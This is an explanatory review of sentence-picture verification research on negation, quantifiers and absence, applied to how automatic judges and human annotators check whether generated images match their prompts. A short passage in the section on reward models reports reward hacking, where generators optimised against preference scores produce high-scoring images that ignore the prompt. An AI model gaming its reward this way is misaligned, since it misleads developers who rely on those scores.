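# How people and models verify that an image or video matches a description

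## What it means to check a picture or video against a description

Sentence-picture verification is the task of deciding whether a description is true of a picture. Psychologists have used it for more than half a century to study how people understand language. A participant reads a sentence such as "The star is above the cross", looks at a drawing, and presses a key for true or false as quickly as possible. Computer scientists later took up the same task to catch errors by programs that make images and videos from written prompts. These programs often leave out something the user asked for or add something the user ruled out. People do some of this checking, but automatic judges, programs that score or decide whether an image matches its description, are faster and cheaper. Developers use their scores to compare generators and to train them.

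Checking an image against the prompt "a wooden table with three cups and no spoon" means answering six questions: whether there is a table and whether there are cups (presence), whether the table is wooden (attribute), whether there are three cups (number), whether they are on the table (relation), and whether the picture is free of spoons (absence). The prompt says only "with", but most readers will take it to mean "on".

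Some of these questions make sense only after others have been answered. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) make the question about a red car's colour depend on whether there is a car. The order matters more with negation. A picture of an empty lawn contains no wooden bench, so a careless checker might pass it for the prompt "a non-wooden bench". In *NegT2IBench*, a set of test prompts about negation, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) therefore require every named object to appear before they check that it lacks what the prompt rules out. They also point out that a generator can succeed by luck. Cups rarely fly, so almost any picture of a cup satisfies "a cup that is not flying", even if the generator ignored the "not".

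A strict verdict passes an image only if every answer is right, which is a harsh standard. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) consider a generator that gets number, layout and absence right 70% of the time each. If the three were independent, it would get all of them right in about 34% of images. They argue that real generators do even worse, because satisfying one constraint tends to upset another. A more lenient method scores an image by the share of answers that are right. A picture with four cups on the wooden table and no spoon fails the strict test but scores five out of six on the lenient one.

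### Faithful, attractive, well described

An image or video is faithful to its description if it shows what the description includes and leaves out what the description excludes. Faithfulness doesn't depend on visual quality. If the prompt is "a wooden table with three cups and no spoons", a blurred snapshot of that scene is faithful, but a beautifully lit still life with a spoon in it is not. A cat under the table doesn't affect faithfulness, because the prompt doesn't mention cats.

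Rating guides for human annotators differ in how well they separate image quality from match to the prompt. The guide in *KnowVis* (2026) lowers an image's quality rating only for visible defects such as blurring, not for factual errors alone. *WeGenBench* (2026) collects judgements of beauty and of match to the prompt independently, so that one does not influence the other. But the guide in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a single "overall quality" that covers both. Under that guide, an image with minor omissions can still earn four points out of five, and raters decide what counts as minor. According to Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), image quality took precedence over match to the prompt in HPDv2, a large collection of human rankings. When a score mixes the two in these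 ways, nobody can tell from it whether the generator followed its prompt.

A sentence can also be true of a picture and still describe it badly. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, give the example of a park photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. The description "A freestanding, open, hexagonal gazebo" serves a blind reader well when the photograph appears in an encyclopedia article on gazebos, but poorly when it appears in one on sculpture. When 16 blind and low-vision participants rated descriptions placed in such articles, a description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how well participants could imagine the picture. A judge given only the image and the sentence has to give the gazebo description the same score in both articles.

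Even a simple description can be true but less informative than it should be. In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) showed people an animation in which a mouse picks up all five carrots, and a cartoon caveman then says it picked up "some of the carrots". When asked whether the caveman was right, adults always objected in some form, while five- and six-year-olds objected only 29% of the time. Katsos and Bishop then let new participants reward the caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. Every adult chose the middle reward, and 16 of the 18 children did so consistently. The children had presumably noticed that the description was too weak but found "wrong" too severe. People differ in how they judge such descriptions when they can only answer yes or no.

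Number words raise a related problem. Singh (2019), in *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, adopts the common assumption that "three" basically means "at least three" and that listeners strengthen it to "exactly three". Under the basic meaning, a table with four cups on it also has three cups on it. Someone who types "three cups" into an image generator almost certainly wants exactly three, so a judge has to apply that reading.

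### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

Seeing a spoon in a picture is enough to confirm that the picture contains one, but no single observation can confirm that it contains none. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that people infer an object is absent when they don't see it and believe they would have seen it if it were there. That belief is about their own eyesight and attention. In experiments with faint stimuli, people tend to take longer to decide that a stimulus was absent than that it was present, and they tend to be less confident in judgments of absence even when they are right.

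"All" behaves like "no" in this respect. Singh models a quantifier as a simple machine that checks objects one at a time. "Some of the cups are red" can be confirmed at the first red cup. "All of the cups are red" can be rejected at the first cup of another colour, but confirmed only after every cup has been checked. Exact numbers also require a complete check, because after finding three cups, a checker still has to make sure there is no fourth. So the table prompt makes two claims of absence, though only one contains the word "no". But some negative sentences don't require a search. For example, "The cup is not red" can be checked by looking at that one cup.

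It is less clear whether people search the whole picture. A viewer who inspects twenty objects one by one for a spoon will find one about halfway through on average if it is there, but must inspect all twenty to establish that it is not. Each extra object should therefore add twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present. Early experiments reported roughly this 2:1 ratio. But *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes later work that found the ratio unreliable, particularly with few objects, and questioned whether people inspect everything before they answer "absent". They may stop when they think they have looked enough. In *Satisfaction of search*, scenes held at most two targets, so participants who stopped before finding two could not know whether they had missed one.

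Vatsa and colleagues warn that automated judges can also mistake a hidden object, such as a spoon behind a cup, for an absent one. The scoring rules of Elfatairy and colleagues deliberately treat a relation as absent if the software does not find it. When the measurements are too ambiguous to say whether a backpack is above a parking meter, "above" fails and "not above" passes. Checking that something is absent takes even longer in a video, because a spoon that appears for only half a second makes "no spoon" false.

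### Four pairings of sentence and picture

A sentence can be affirmative or negative, which linguists call its polarity, and it can be true or false of a picture. Most of the psychological literature, including *Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), abbreviates the four combinations as TA (true affirmative), FA (false affirmative), TN (true negative) and FN (false negative).

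| Sentence | Picture of a red cup | Picture of a blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup is red" | true affirmative (TA) | false affirmative (FA) |
| "The cup is not red" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

In this literature, a false negative is a sentence that contains a negation and is paired with a picture that makes it false, so a participant who answers "false" is correct. These terms have different meanings in medicine, where a false negative is a test result that misses an illness.

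### Generators, judges and reward models

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. In training, developers add random noise to real images until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. This basic procedure has no step that counts the objects in the picture. Text-to-video generators largely build on the same methods, according to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026). Some use flow matching, which learns a continuous path from noise to finished video, and others are autoregressive, producing a video piece by piece, each based on the earlier ones.

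A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into a form a language model can use, and the language model, which processes them together with the question and generates a reply. Given the table picture and the question "Is there a spoon?", the model outputs a yes or a no, with a probability for each. The older CLIP, as *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, encodes image and text separately and aligns the two sets of vectors. It can therefore measure how close a picture is to a sentence but cannot answer a question about the picture.

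A preference reward model is trained on people's choices between outputs to predict which one they would prefer, and it expresses the prediction as a single number. PickScore, for instance, was trained on the choices of web app users who typed in prompts and picked the image they liked better. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, developers use such scores to filter training data, compare generators, select the best of several images, and train generators to score higher. Training generators this way can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite cases where optimisation produced high-scoring images that ignored the prompt.

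Automatic judges of faithfulness come in four main kinds. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three in the list, and *NegT2IBench* is an example of the last.

- A similarity score, such as CLIPScore, turns the image and the text into vectors and measures how close they are.
- A whole-prompt judge, such as VQAScore, asks a vision-language model one yes/no question about the entire description.
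- A question-list judge, such as TIFA or DSG, splits the description into many small questions, answers each from the image and combines the answers.
- A detector-based judge locates the objects and applies fixed rules to their number, colour, position or depth.

Researchers sometimes use preference reward models as judges as well, although what those models learned to predict is liking.

### Measuring agreement

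Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. If both give yes/no verdicts, the usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose an annotator and a judge each pass 50 of 100 images, and their verdicts match on 80. If each had picked its 50 at random, they would have matched on about 50. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been: (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when nearly all the images are good. If the annotator passes 90 and the judge passes all 100, they match on 90, but chance alone would also produce 90 matches, so kappa is 0.

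Some papers multiply kappa by 100. Elfatairy and colleagues, for example, report 72.0 for their detector-based judge and 65.6 for one annotator against the others. They compared the software with the majority vote of three annotators, but compared each annotator with the majority of the remaining two, which is a noisier target, so the software's higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than a person.

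For scores on a scale, researchers use rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. Suppose people rank four images 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The judge orders five of the six pairs the same way as people and one the opposite way. Kendall's tau is the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho, which uses the squared differences in rank, gives 0.8 for the same data, so the two are not interchangeable. Both equal 1 when the order is identical, and values near 0 mean little or no relation.

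Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge that scored every image between 0.90 and 0.95 could rank them exactly as people do and still be useless for deciding which images to reject. Agreement with people also depends on whether the judge is ranking single images or whole generators, because errors on single images tend to average out over a generator. In *WeGenBench*, the best method for scoring prompt match reaches a rho of 0.91 when it ranks generators, but its ranking score for pairs of images is 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

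### What each kind of evidence can show

Timed laboratory experiments show which pairings of sentence and picture take people more effort, and the pattern of times gives clues to the mental steps, though these can be ambiguous. For example, when true and false negative sentences take equally long on average, Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a mixture of two procedures with opposite effects on response times, but an average cannot show who used which procedure. The stimuli are also mostly short sentences and simple drawings, which are very different from a crowded generated scene.

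Annotators can rate crowded scenes, but their ratings depend on how the researcher asks. Eldesokey and colleagues had six annotators judge visual flaws in generated images. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.39 when they used a five-point scale and 0.82 when they painted over the flawed regions instead. High agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict, since all six people can overlook the same detail.

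Controlled tests of judges change only one thing at a time, for instance by asking about "a red cup" and then "a non-red cup". If the judge does worse on the second, the negation is very likely the reason. But researchers write these prompts from templates, so the results do not measure how often judges fail this way on prompts people actually type.

Experiments that train or steer a generator to raise a reward show which images score highly under that reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues left a generator's weights unchanged and adjusted only its starting noise to raise the score. The prompts did not mention race. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White after the optimisation. Such results depend partly on the generator and the optimisation method, so they repeated the procedure with several generators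 and compared it with a reward that was not learned from data.

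## Timed experiments on affirmative and negative sentences

Most timed research on negation builds on the version of sentence-picture verification that Clark and Chase described in *On the Process of Comparing Sentences Against Pictures* (1972). Each drawing shows a star and a plus, one above the other. The sentence starts with either symbol and uses "is" or "is not" and "above" or "below", which makes eight sentences and, with two possible drawings, 16 combinations. Psychology Software Tools, which supplies a ready-made version of the experiment, notes that Clark and Chase found people process "above" faster than "below", so it is simplest to look at the "above" sentences alone.

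In Experiment 2, Clark and Chase used both orders, sentence first and picture first. These are the results for "above" with the sentence first. The examples assume the star is on top.

| Pairing | Example | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | "The star is above the plus" | 1500 ms | 6.2% |
| False affirmative | "The plus is above the star" | 1728 ms | 8.6% |
| False negative | "The star is not above the plus" | 2246 ms | 10.4% |
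| True negative | "The plus is not above the star" | 2269 ms | 17.4% |

Negation time is the time that the word "not" adds to verification. The two negative sentences took 2257.5 ms on average and the two affirmative sentences took 1614 ms, so negation time was 643.5 ms.

Falsification time is the extra time people need when the core of the sentence, the part without "not", is false of the picture. The core of "The plus is not above the star" is "The plus is above the star". If the star is above the plus, the core is false but the whole sentence is true. The calculation therefore subtracts the time for true affirmatives from the time for false ones (1728 − 1500 = 228 ms), and the time for false negatives from the time for true ones (2269 − 2246 = 23 ms). The average of the two differences is 125.5 ms, which obscures the important fact that the effect is about ten times larger for affirmative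 sentences than for negative ones.

Error rates matter more than response times to anyone who relies on people to check images. Clark and Chase's participants wrongly rejected about one in six negative sentences that were true, and they accepted false ones less often. So a hurried checker seems more likely to fail an image that respects a "not" than to pass one that violates it. The participants were under time pressure, and annotators who can take their time presumably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

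### Models that count mental comparisons

Clark and Chase supposed that people convert the sentence and the picture into the same abstract format and then compare them part by part. "The plus is not above the star" becomes something like not[above(plus, star)], and a picture of a star above a plus becomes above(star, plus). A mental marker starts at "true" and flips at every mismatch, and each flip takes time. Here the inner parts differ, so the marker flips to "false", and the "not" has no counterpart in the picture, so it flips back to "true". A false negative sentence needs only the flip for "not", so people should judge it faster. The model also includes some extra time for taking in a negative sentence.

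Carpenter and Just proposed a simpler model in *Sentence Comprehension* (1975). Its only operation is a comparison that always takes the same time. The model represents the picture with the star on top as (STAR, TOP). An affirmative sentence has the same kind of pair inside an affirmative marker, as in [AFF (STAR, TOP)], and a negative sentence adds a negative marker around that, as in {NEG [AFF (STAR, TOP)]}. The picture counts as affirmative by default, so AFF matches it and NEG does not.

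People then compare the parts from the inside out. When they find a mismatch, they mark that part as settled, treat it as a match from then on, and start again from the innermost part. They stop once they get through every part without a mismatch. They answer "true" if the total number of mismatches was even and "false" if it was odd.

| Pairing | Successive passes | Comparisons | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
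| True affirmative | core matches, AFF matches | 2 | 0 |
| False affirmative | core fails; then core and AFF match | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| False negative | core and AFF match, NEG fails; then all three match | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 |
| True negative | core fails; then core and AFF match, NEG fails; then all three match | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 2 |

Let k be the time needed to verify a true affirmative, which includes seeing the picture, making two comparisons and pressing the key. With one comparison as the unit of time, the four pairings take k, k + 1, k + 4 and k + 5. Negation adds four units and falsification adds one. A straight line through Clark and Chase's four times has a slope of about 159 ms per comparison and accounts for 97% of the variation among them. This fit gives the model only limited support, because any model with a wide gap between affirmatives and negatives will fit four such points fairly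 well.

Cheng and Huang (1980), in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, put the usual ratio of negation time to falsification time at about 4:1 when the sentence comes first and about 2:1 when the picture does. Carpenter and Just suggested that people who have already seen the picture represent a negative sentence differently, with NEG replacing AFF instead of enclosing it. A negative sentence then has two parts to compare instead of three, and the four pairings need k, k + 1, k + 2 and k + 3 comparisons. This halves negation time, which produces the 2:1 ratio.

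Catlin and Jones pointed out in 1976 that negation time had not shrunk when the picture came first. The ratio of negation time to falsification time fell because falsification took longer. In 1978 Shoben tried to defend the model. He kept the three-part representation of negative sentences for both orders and added Clark and Chase's idea that people sometimes recode a sentence before comparing it with the picture. His version predicts times of k, k + 2, k + 4 and k + 6 for picture-first trials, so negation adds four units and falsification adds two. It also predicts that the order of picture and sentence does not affect the time for true affirmatives or false negatives. Cheng and Huang object that Clark and Chase's own Experiment 2 contradicts this, since both took longer when the picture came first.

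They also doubted that falsification time comes from comparing at all. In their first experiment, 30 students in Taiwan checked Chinese sentences such as "The figure on the right is a triangle" against shapes drawn in dots. Half of the shapes had random dots scattered over them. If people compare only after they recognise the shape, the extra dots should slow true and false sentences equally. Instead, false affirmatives took 199 ms longer than true ones with clear shapes, but only 153 ms longer with obscured ones. For negative sentences, the difference fell from 120 to 101 ms, which could be due to chance.

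Cheng and Huang concluded that reading "triangle" prepares people to see a triangle, and that part of falsification time is the delay when they see something else. In a second experiment, participants only had to name pictures, and they were faster when the picture matched the sentence before it. In a third, grouping sentences of the same type into blocks reduced falsification time but hardly affected negation time. This suggests that falsification time and negation time have different sources, although Clark and Chase had traced both largely to one operation, as had Carpenter and Just. Cheng and Huang attributed negation time to the effort of suppressing the response that the core of the sentence suggests.

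Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever (1976), in *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, made the more basic criticism that the models start from representations people build for this particular task, and do not explain how people form them from the words or the drawing. At best, they argued, the models describe how people check sentences they have already understood against pictures they have already seen. This is a serious limitation for the study of language, but it matters less for the study of how people check images, since that is what the models describe.

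However, the task of judging truth may not be the only cause of this pattern. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Kaup and colleagues that did not require this judgment. Participants read sentences such as "The star is not above the plus" and said only whether the sentence had mentioned both of the objects in a picture. They still answered faster after false negatives than after true negatives.

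### Two ways to check a negative sentence

In the models of the 1970s, everyone checks a negative sentence in the same way. But in some experiments people answer faster when a negative sentence is false, in others they answer faster when it is true, and in others there is no difference. Wang and colleagues explain these conflicting results with two checking procedures.

In the positive-first procedure, a person tests the sentence without its negation and then reverses the answer. To check "The cup is not red", they ask whether the cup is red, and if it is, they answer "false". Similarly, to check that an image has no spoon, a question-list judge can ask "Is there a spoon?" and fail the image if the answer is "yes". In the direct procedure, a person works out what would make the sentence true and looks for that. To check "The door is not closed", they look for an open door.

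The procedures predict opposite results. Suppose a person takes *a* milliseconds to find that a statement fits the picture, and *f* milliseconds more to find that it doesn't.

- With the positive-first procedure, reversing the answer adds r. A false negative sentence has a true core and takes a + r, while a true negative takes a + f + r. The true sentence is slower.
- With the direct procedure, working out what to look for adds c. A true negative takes c + a and a false negative c + a + f. The false sentence is slower.

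If people use the positive-first procedure on a share p of negative trials, true negatives will take (2p − 1)f longer than false ones on average, so the difference disappears at p = 0.5. A mix of procedures may explain why Clark and Chase found a gap of 228 ms between true and false affirmatives but only 23 ms between true and false negatives. With f at 228 ms, p would be about 0.55, assuming that f is the same under both procedures. Cheng and Huang suggest another possible reason for the small gap, which is that the mental steps in checking a negative sentence may overlap in time.

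Individual results give better evidence than averages. In *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978) let 70 students study each star-and-plus sentence for as long as they wanted. When the students pressed a key, the sentence disappeared, and the picture appeared half a second later. This separated reading time from checking time. Overall, Carpenter and Just's model accounted for 89% of the variation in checking times, compared with the usual 95–99%. Students checked true negative sentences slightly faster than false negative ones (1172 and 1195 ms), whereas the model predicts the opposite. They still made more errors on the true negatives (13.2% against 9.8%).

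The average combined very different students. For each student, MacLeod and colleagues calculated the correlation between the four checking times and the number of comparisons in the model. The correlations ranged from −0.877 to 0.998. They classed the model's fit as good for 43 students, poor for 16 and in between for 11.

| | Well fitted (43) | Poorly fitted (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sentence | 1652 ms | 2579 ms |
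| Checking the picture | 1210 ms | 651 ms |
| Spatial ability score | 49 | 60 |
| Verbal ability score | 53 | 56 |

The poorly fitted students spent almost a second longer on the sentence than the well-fitted students, then about half as long on the picture. Their checking times depended only on whether the right answer was "true" or "false", not on whether the sentence contained "not", or "below" instead of "above". Apparently they had turned the sentence into a mental picture of the right arrangement before they pressed the key, and then only had to compare the two pictures. Reading and checking together took them 3230 ms, against 2862 ms for the well-fitted group.

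MacLeod and colleagues sorted the students by how well the model fitted them, so the larger group's good fit is not evidence for the model. But they did not use the reading times or ability scores to sort the students. The ability scores came from a college entrance test that most students had taken two or three years earlier, and were available for 27 well-fitted and 12 poorly fitted students. Almost nobody with a spatial score below 55 was in the poorly fitted group, while above 55 the two groups were about equally common.

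The scores also help to rule out the possibility that students reworded "not above" as "below" while reading, then checked the affirmative sentence. If they had, verbal ability should have predicted their speed. In the poorly fitted group it did not, once MacLeod and colleagues allowed for spatial ability, which strongly predicted speed (a correlation of −0.64 with checking time). In the well-fitted group, verbal ability was the better predictor. However, twelve people are few for such a comparison, and Wang and colleagues mention critics who warn that people with similar patterns of times may be using different strategies.

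### Time to prepare, and what "not" leaves open

People can also change their procedure when the task changes. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, tested 16 Hebrew-speaking students with sentences about a stick and a ball. Half saw the sentence and the picture together. The other half saw the sentence for five seconds, then waited five seconds for the picture.

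| | Together | Picture after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 1564 ms | 727 ms |
| False affirmative | 1833 ms | 884 ms |
| False negative | 2542 ms | 869 ms |
| True negative | 2733 ms | 753 ms |

When the sentence and picture appeared together, "not" added more than 900 ms to response times, and true negatives were the slowest. When the picture came after a delay, "not" no longer slowed responses, and only a 137 ms difference between "true" and "false" remained. Most of the students in the delay condition whom Tversky questioned afterwards said they had imagined what would appear in each position. The delay gave them time to do the hard part before the picture appeared, and the measured times exclude that work because the clock started with the picture.

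Showing the sentence shortly before the picture may not be enough to change how people compare the two. MacLeod and colleagues note that when Carpenter and Just showed the sentence for two seconds and the picture immediately afterwards, Carpenter and Just's model still fitted. An annotator who reads a prompt and then waits for the image to load might still handle "not" differently from one who sees both together, but none of these studies tested this with real prompts.

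How people check a negative sentence also depends on how many alternatives it leaves. A door that is not closed is open, so it is easy to work out what to look for, but a coat that is not red can be any other colour, so there is no single picture to imagine. Wang and colleagues cite work by Mayo and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of predicate and found that people relied on the positive core ("red" in "not red") only when it had several opposites. Orenes and colleagues later found something similar.

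How many opposites a word has can depend on the experiment as well as on the word itself. In Clark and Chase's drawings, one symbol is always on top, so "The star is not above the plus" can only mean that the plus is above the star. Kroll and Corrigan added some drawings with the symbols side by side, so "not above" could be true in more than one way, and fewer participants used the direct procedure. Generated images rarely limit the possibilities to two. For a prompt like "a non-red car in front of a house with no chimney", the positive-first procedure is probably the natural one, although the experiments on simple drawings cannot confirm this.

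### The question behind the sentence

Outside the laboratory, people usually say "The banana isn't peeled" because someone has asked whether it is or assumed that it is. Wang and colleagues suspected that this is why people so often think of the positive core ("The banana is peeled") when they read or hear a negative sentence, and they ran two experiments to test this.

The first experiment, Experiment 1a, presented the sentences without context. Each display had a sentence on the left and two objects on the right, such as a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana. Every predicate had a single opposite, and the pairs were peeled or unpeeled, open or closed, and folded or unfolded. Thirty-one participants remained after two were excluded for making too many errors. They were slower on negative sentences than on affirmative ones, and slower to answer "false" than "true". The delay for "false" did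 not differ reliably between affirmative and negative sentences, so on average participants seem to have used the direct procedure. But they made more errors on true negatives than on false ones, and 11 participants tended to have the response times that the positive-first procedure predicts, so some may have checked the core first.

In Experiment 1b, a question appeared for a second and a half before the answer and the picture. On some trials it was a yes/no question, "Is the apple peeled?", with the answer "It is" or "It isn't". On others it was "Which one is peeled?" or "Which one isn't peeled?", with the answer "The apple". "It isn't" and "The apple" in answer to "Which one isn't peeled?" both meant that the apple isn't peeled. The yes/no question raises the possibility that the apple is peeled, whereas "Which one isn't peeled?" presupposes that something is unpeeled and leaves open only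 what it is.

The type of question changed the pattern of response times among the 57 participants whose data Wang and colleagues analysed. After a yes/no question, false affirmatives took almost a fifth longer than true ones, but true and false negatives took about the same time (2704 and 2658 ms). A mixture of the two procedures would produce this pattern. After a "which" question, people took about 10% longer to answer "false" than "true", whether the claim was affirmative or negative, as expected from the direct procedure. Thirty-four of the 57 participants showed signs of the positive-first procedure after yes/no questions but not after "which" questions, even though the trials were mixed together in one session.

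The count of 34 deserves some caution because Wang and colleagues grouped participants by their times after yes/no questions. Participants who were in an extreme group partly by chance would tend to have less extreme times on other trials, so some of the apparent switching would have occurred even if context had no effect. The difference between the two contexts across all participants does not have this problem.

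The result could have another cause, though. With "Which one isn't peeled?", people read the "isn't" a second and a half before the picture appeared. With "Is the apple peeled?", they read "isn't" only in the answer, beside the picture. So the "which" question also gave them a head start on the negation, much like Tversky's delay. They could even look for the unpeeled object as soon as the picture appeared and then check whether it was an apple. Wang and colleagues say their results challenge explanations based on timing because they did not delay the picture. They showed the picture with the answer, but it still came after the "isn't" in the "which" question. An experiment that gave both kinds of question the same head start would show whether this difference in timing explains the result.

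Under either explanation, the wording of a question matters when collecting human judgements of images. "Is there a spoon in the picture?" and "Which of these pictures has no spoon?" are about the same fact, but people can check it differently depending on which question they are asked.

### Do people have to think of the positive first?

Psychologists disagree about why people represent the positive core of a negative sentence. Composite accounts hold that people understand "The door is not open" by representing an open door and, separately, its negation. Clark and Chase, like Carpenter and Just, assumed that these representations are abstract. Kaup and colleagues think they are closer to simulations, in which people first imagine an open door and then reject it. *On truth and polarity in negation processing* (2023) connects this view to the broader theory that people understand language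 by re-creating what they have seen and felt.

Wang and colleagues defend the opposing view, that people think directly of the situation the sentence conveys. If you know that John is either at home or at the cinema, and someone says "John is not at the cinema", you think of him at home. On this account, people think of the core only when the context suggests that someone takes it to be possible. A negative sentence with no context suggests this, because people often use "not" to correct an assumption. So both sides expect people to think of the core when they read a negative sentence on its own, but they disagree about whether people can avoid it.

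This question is hard to settle with response times alone. When participants show no trace of the core, defenders of composite accounts can reply that the participants had time to convert the sentence into an affirmative one, or that the first step was over before the experimenter measured anything. Several researchers have therefore recorded the brain's response to the word or picture that makes the sentence true or false. They mostly look at the N400, a change in scalp voltage that peaks around 400 ms after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

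The classic result supports composite accounts. *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011) describes how Fischler and colleagues had people read sentences such as "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The N400 was larger for "tree", although "tree" makes the sentence true. The brain seemed to respond as if the "not" were missing. But people associate robins with birds regardless of the sentence, so the smaller response to "bird" might reflect only that association and not how people understand "not".

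Rück and colleagues describe a study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg in which true negatives no longer caused extra difficulty when the context gave an obvious reason for the "not", as in "With proper equipment, scuba diving is not dangerous". In a follow-up, Nieuwland found the earlier pattern only for words that readers could not easily predict. For predictable words, truth had the same effect in negative sentences as in affirmative ones. Sentence structure may have a similar influence. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* (2023) cites evidence that a cleft sentence, such as "It is the banana that isn't peeled", changes how strongly people represent the positive core.

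Herbert and Kübler summarise an experiment in which a picture appeared 300 or 1500 ms after a negative sentence. At 300 ms the N400 was larger for pictures that made the sentence true, as in Fischler's study, but at 1500 ms it was larger for pictures that made the sentence false. Participants had apparently taken the "not" into account by then, which fits Tversky's response-time results. In their own study, Herbert and Kübler played 18 people spoken sentences such as "Dogs cannot bark", with a 1500 ms pause before the last word. Brain activity 600 to 1000 ms after that word differed between true and false sentences, even though participants didn't have to press a key.

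Composite accounts predict a late effect of "not", but finding one does not prove them right, because someone who goes directly from "not open" to "closed" also needs time to do it. Rück and colleagues also point out a circularity in this research. Some researchers assume that people take in the "not" immediately and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and test whether people take it in immediately. Neither assumption has independent support.

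The researchers measured response times again and tried to remove both suspected causes, word associations and unpredictable endings. Participants saw two shapes, such as a white square and a black circle, and judged sentences such as "The circle is not white". Circles have no particular association with white or black. To vary predictability, some pairs of shapes differed in only one property, such as colour, and others in two, such as colour and size. In a preliminary test, other participants completed "The circle is not ..." with the expected word about 84% of the time when the shapes differed in one property, and much less often when they differed in two.

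The 40 participants whose data Rück and colleagues analysed still showed the usual pattern. They responded faster to true affirmatives than to false ones, but no faster to true negatives than to false ones, and they made more errors on true negatives. The pattern should have vanished if word associations caused it, and it should have vanished for the predictable sentences if unpredictable endings caused it. If anything, it was clearest for the predictable sentences. Rück and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have different causes in different experiments. When people have to judge truth, it may come from the work of reaching a verdict, and when researchers record brain responses during reading, it may come from associations or predictability. The first explanation would be useful for studying image checking, which also depends on a verdict. But as Rück and colleagues acknowledge, their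 proposal doesn't explain Kaup's experiment, in which people showed the same pattern without judging truth.

More recent studies track where people look. In *Looks at what isn't there* (2024), participants saw two pictures side by side, such as a burst balloon and an intact one, and then heard "Sarah didn't pierce the balloon" while the screen was blank. People tend to look at the place where they saw what they are thinking of, so their eye movements can show which balloon they have in mind as the sentence unfolds. Looking first towards where the burst balloon had been and then towards the intact one would favour composite accounts, while looking straight towards the intact one would favour the direct route. The study used Croatian as well as English because Croatian speakers say the equivalent of "Nobody didn't pierce the balloon" to mean that nobody pierced it. *Mental simulation of the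 factual and the illusory in negation processing* (2024), which also used a blank screen, described the order of these mental steps as still vigorously debated.

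## Experiments on "most", "every" and exact numbers

People can check a sentence about quantity in several ways, just as they can a negative one. "Most of the dots are yellow" is true if the yellow dots outnumber all the others. Linguists call this requirement the sentence's truth condition. It determines which pictures make the sentence true, but not how anyone finds out. Suppose a picture has 14 yellow dots and 6 blue ones. At least three methods give the right answer:

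- Pairing off: match each blue dot with a yellow one. Some yellow dots remain, so the sentence is true.
- Comparing: find the number of yellow dots and the number of other dots, and see which is greater (14 > 6).
- Subtracting: take the number of yellow dots from the total to get the number of others, then compare (20 − 14 = 6, and 14 > 6).

The methods always give the same answer if people make no mistakes. But people who see a picture only briefly do make mistakes, and each method should produce a different pattern of errors. Researchers can therefore infer from the errors which method people used.

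### Estimating, recognising and counting

When people have no time to count, they rely on the approximate number system, an ability to estimate how many things they see or hear. Infants, rats and pigeons have it too, according to *The Meaning of ‘Most’* (Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, 2009). Adults who see 25 dots for a quarter of a second most often say "twenty-five", but sometimes say "twenty" or "thirty".

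The error grows in proportion to the number. In the standard model, estimates of n objects have a standard deviation of w × n, where w, the Weber fraction, measures a person's imprecision. If w is 0.2, about two-thirds of estimates of 10 dots fall between 8 and 12, and about two-thirds of estimates of 100 dots fall between 80 and 120. When people compare a larger group of a objects with a smaller group of b, the probability that they pick the larger one is

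Φ((a − b) / (w√(a² + b²)))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For 12 dots against 9, with w at 0.2, the fraction is 3 / (0.2 × 15) = 1, and the probability is 84%. It is also 84% for 120 against 90, because only the ratio matters.

People recognise up to three or four objects at a glance with hardly any error, which psychologists call subitising. This may be because small groups form familiar patterns, since two objects make a line and three usually make a triangle. Counting works for any number but takes time. Hunter and Wellwood suggest in *Linguistic meanings interpreted* that a person might count if 11 of 20 dots are yellow but estimate if 146 of 173 are.

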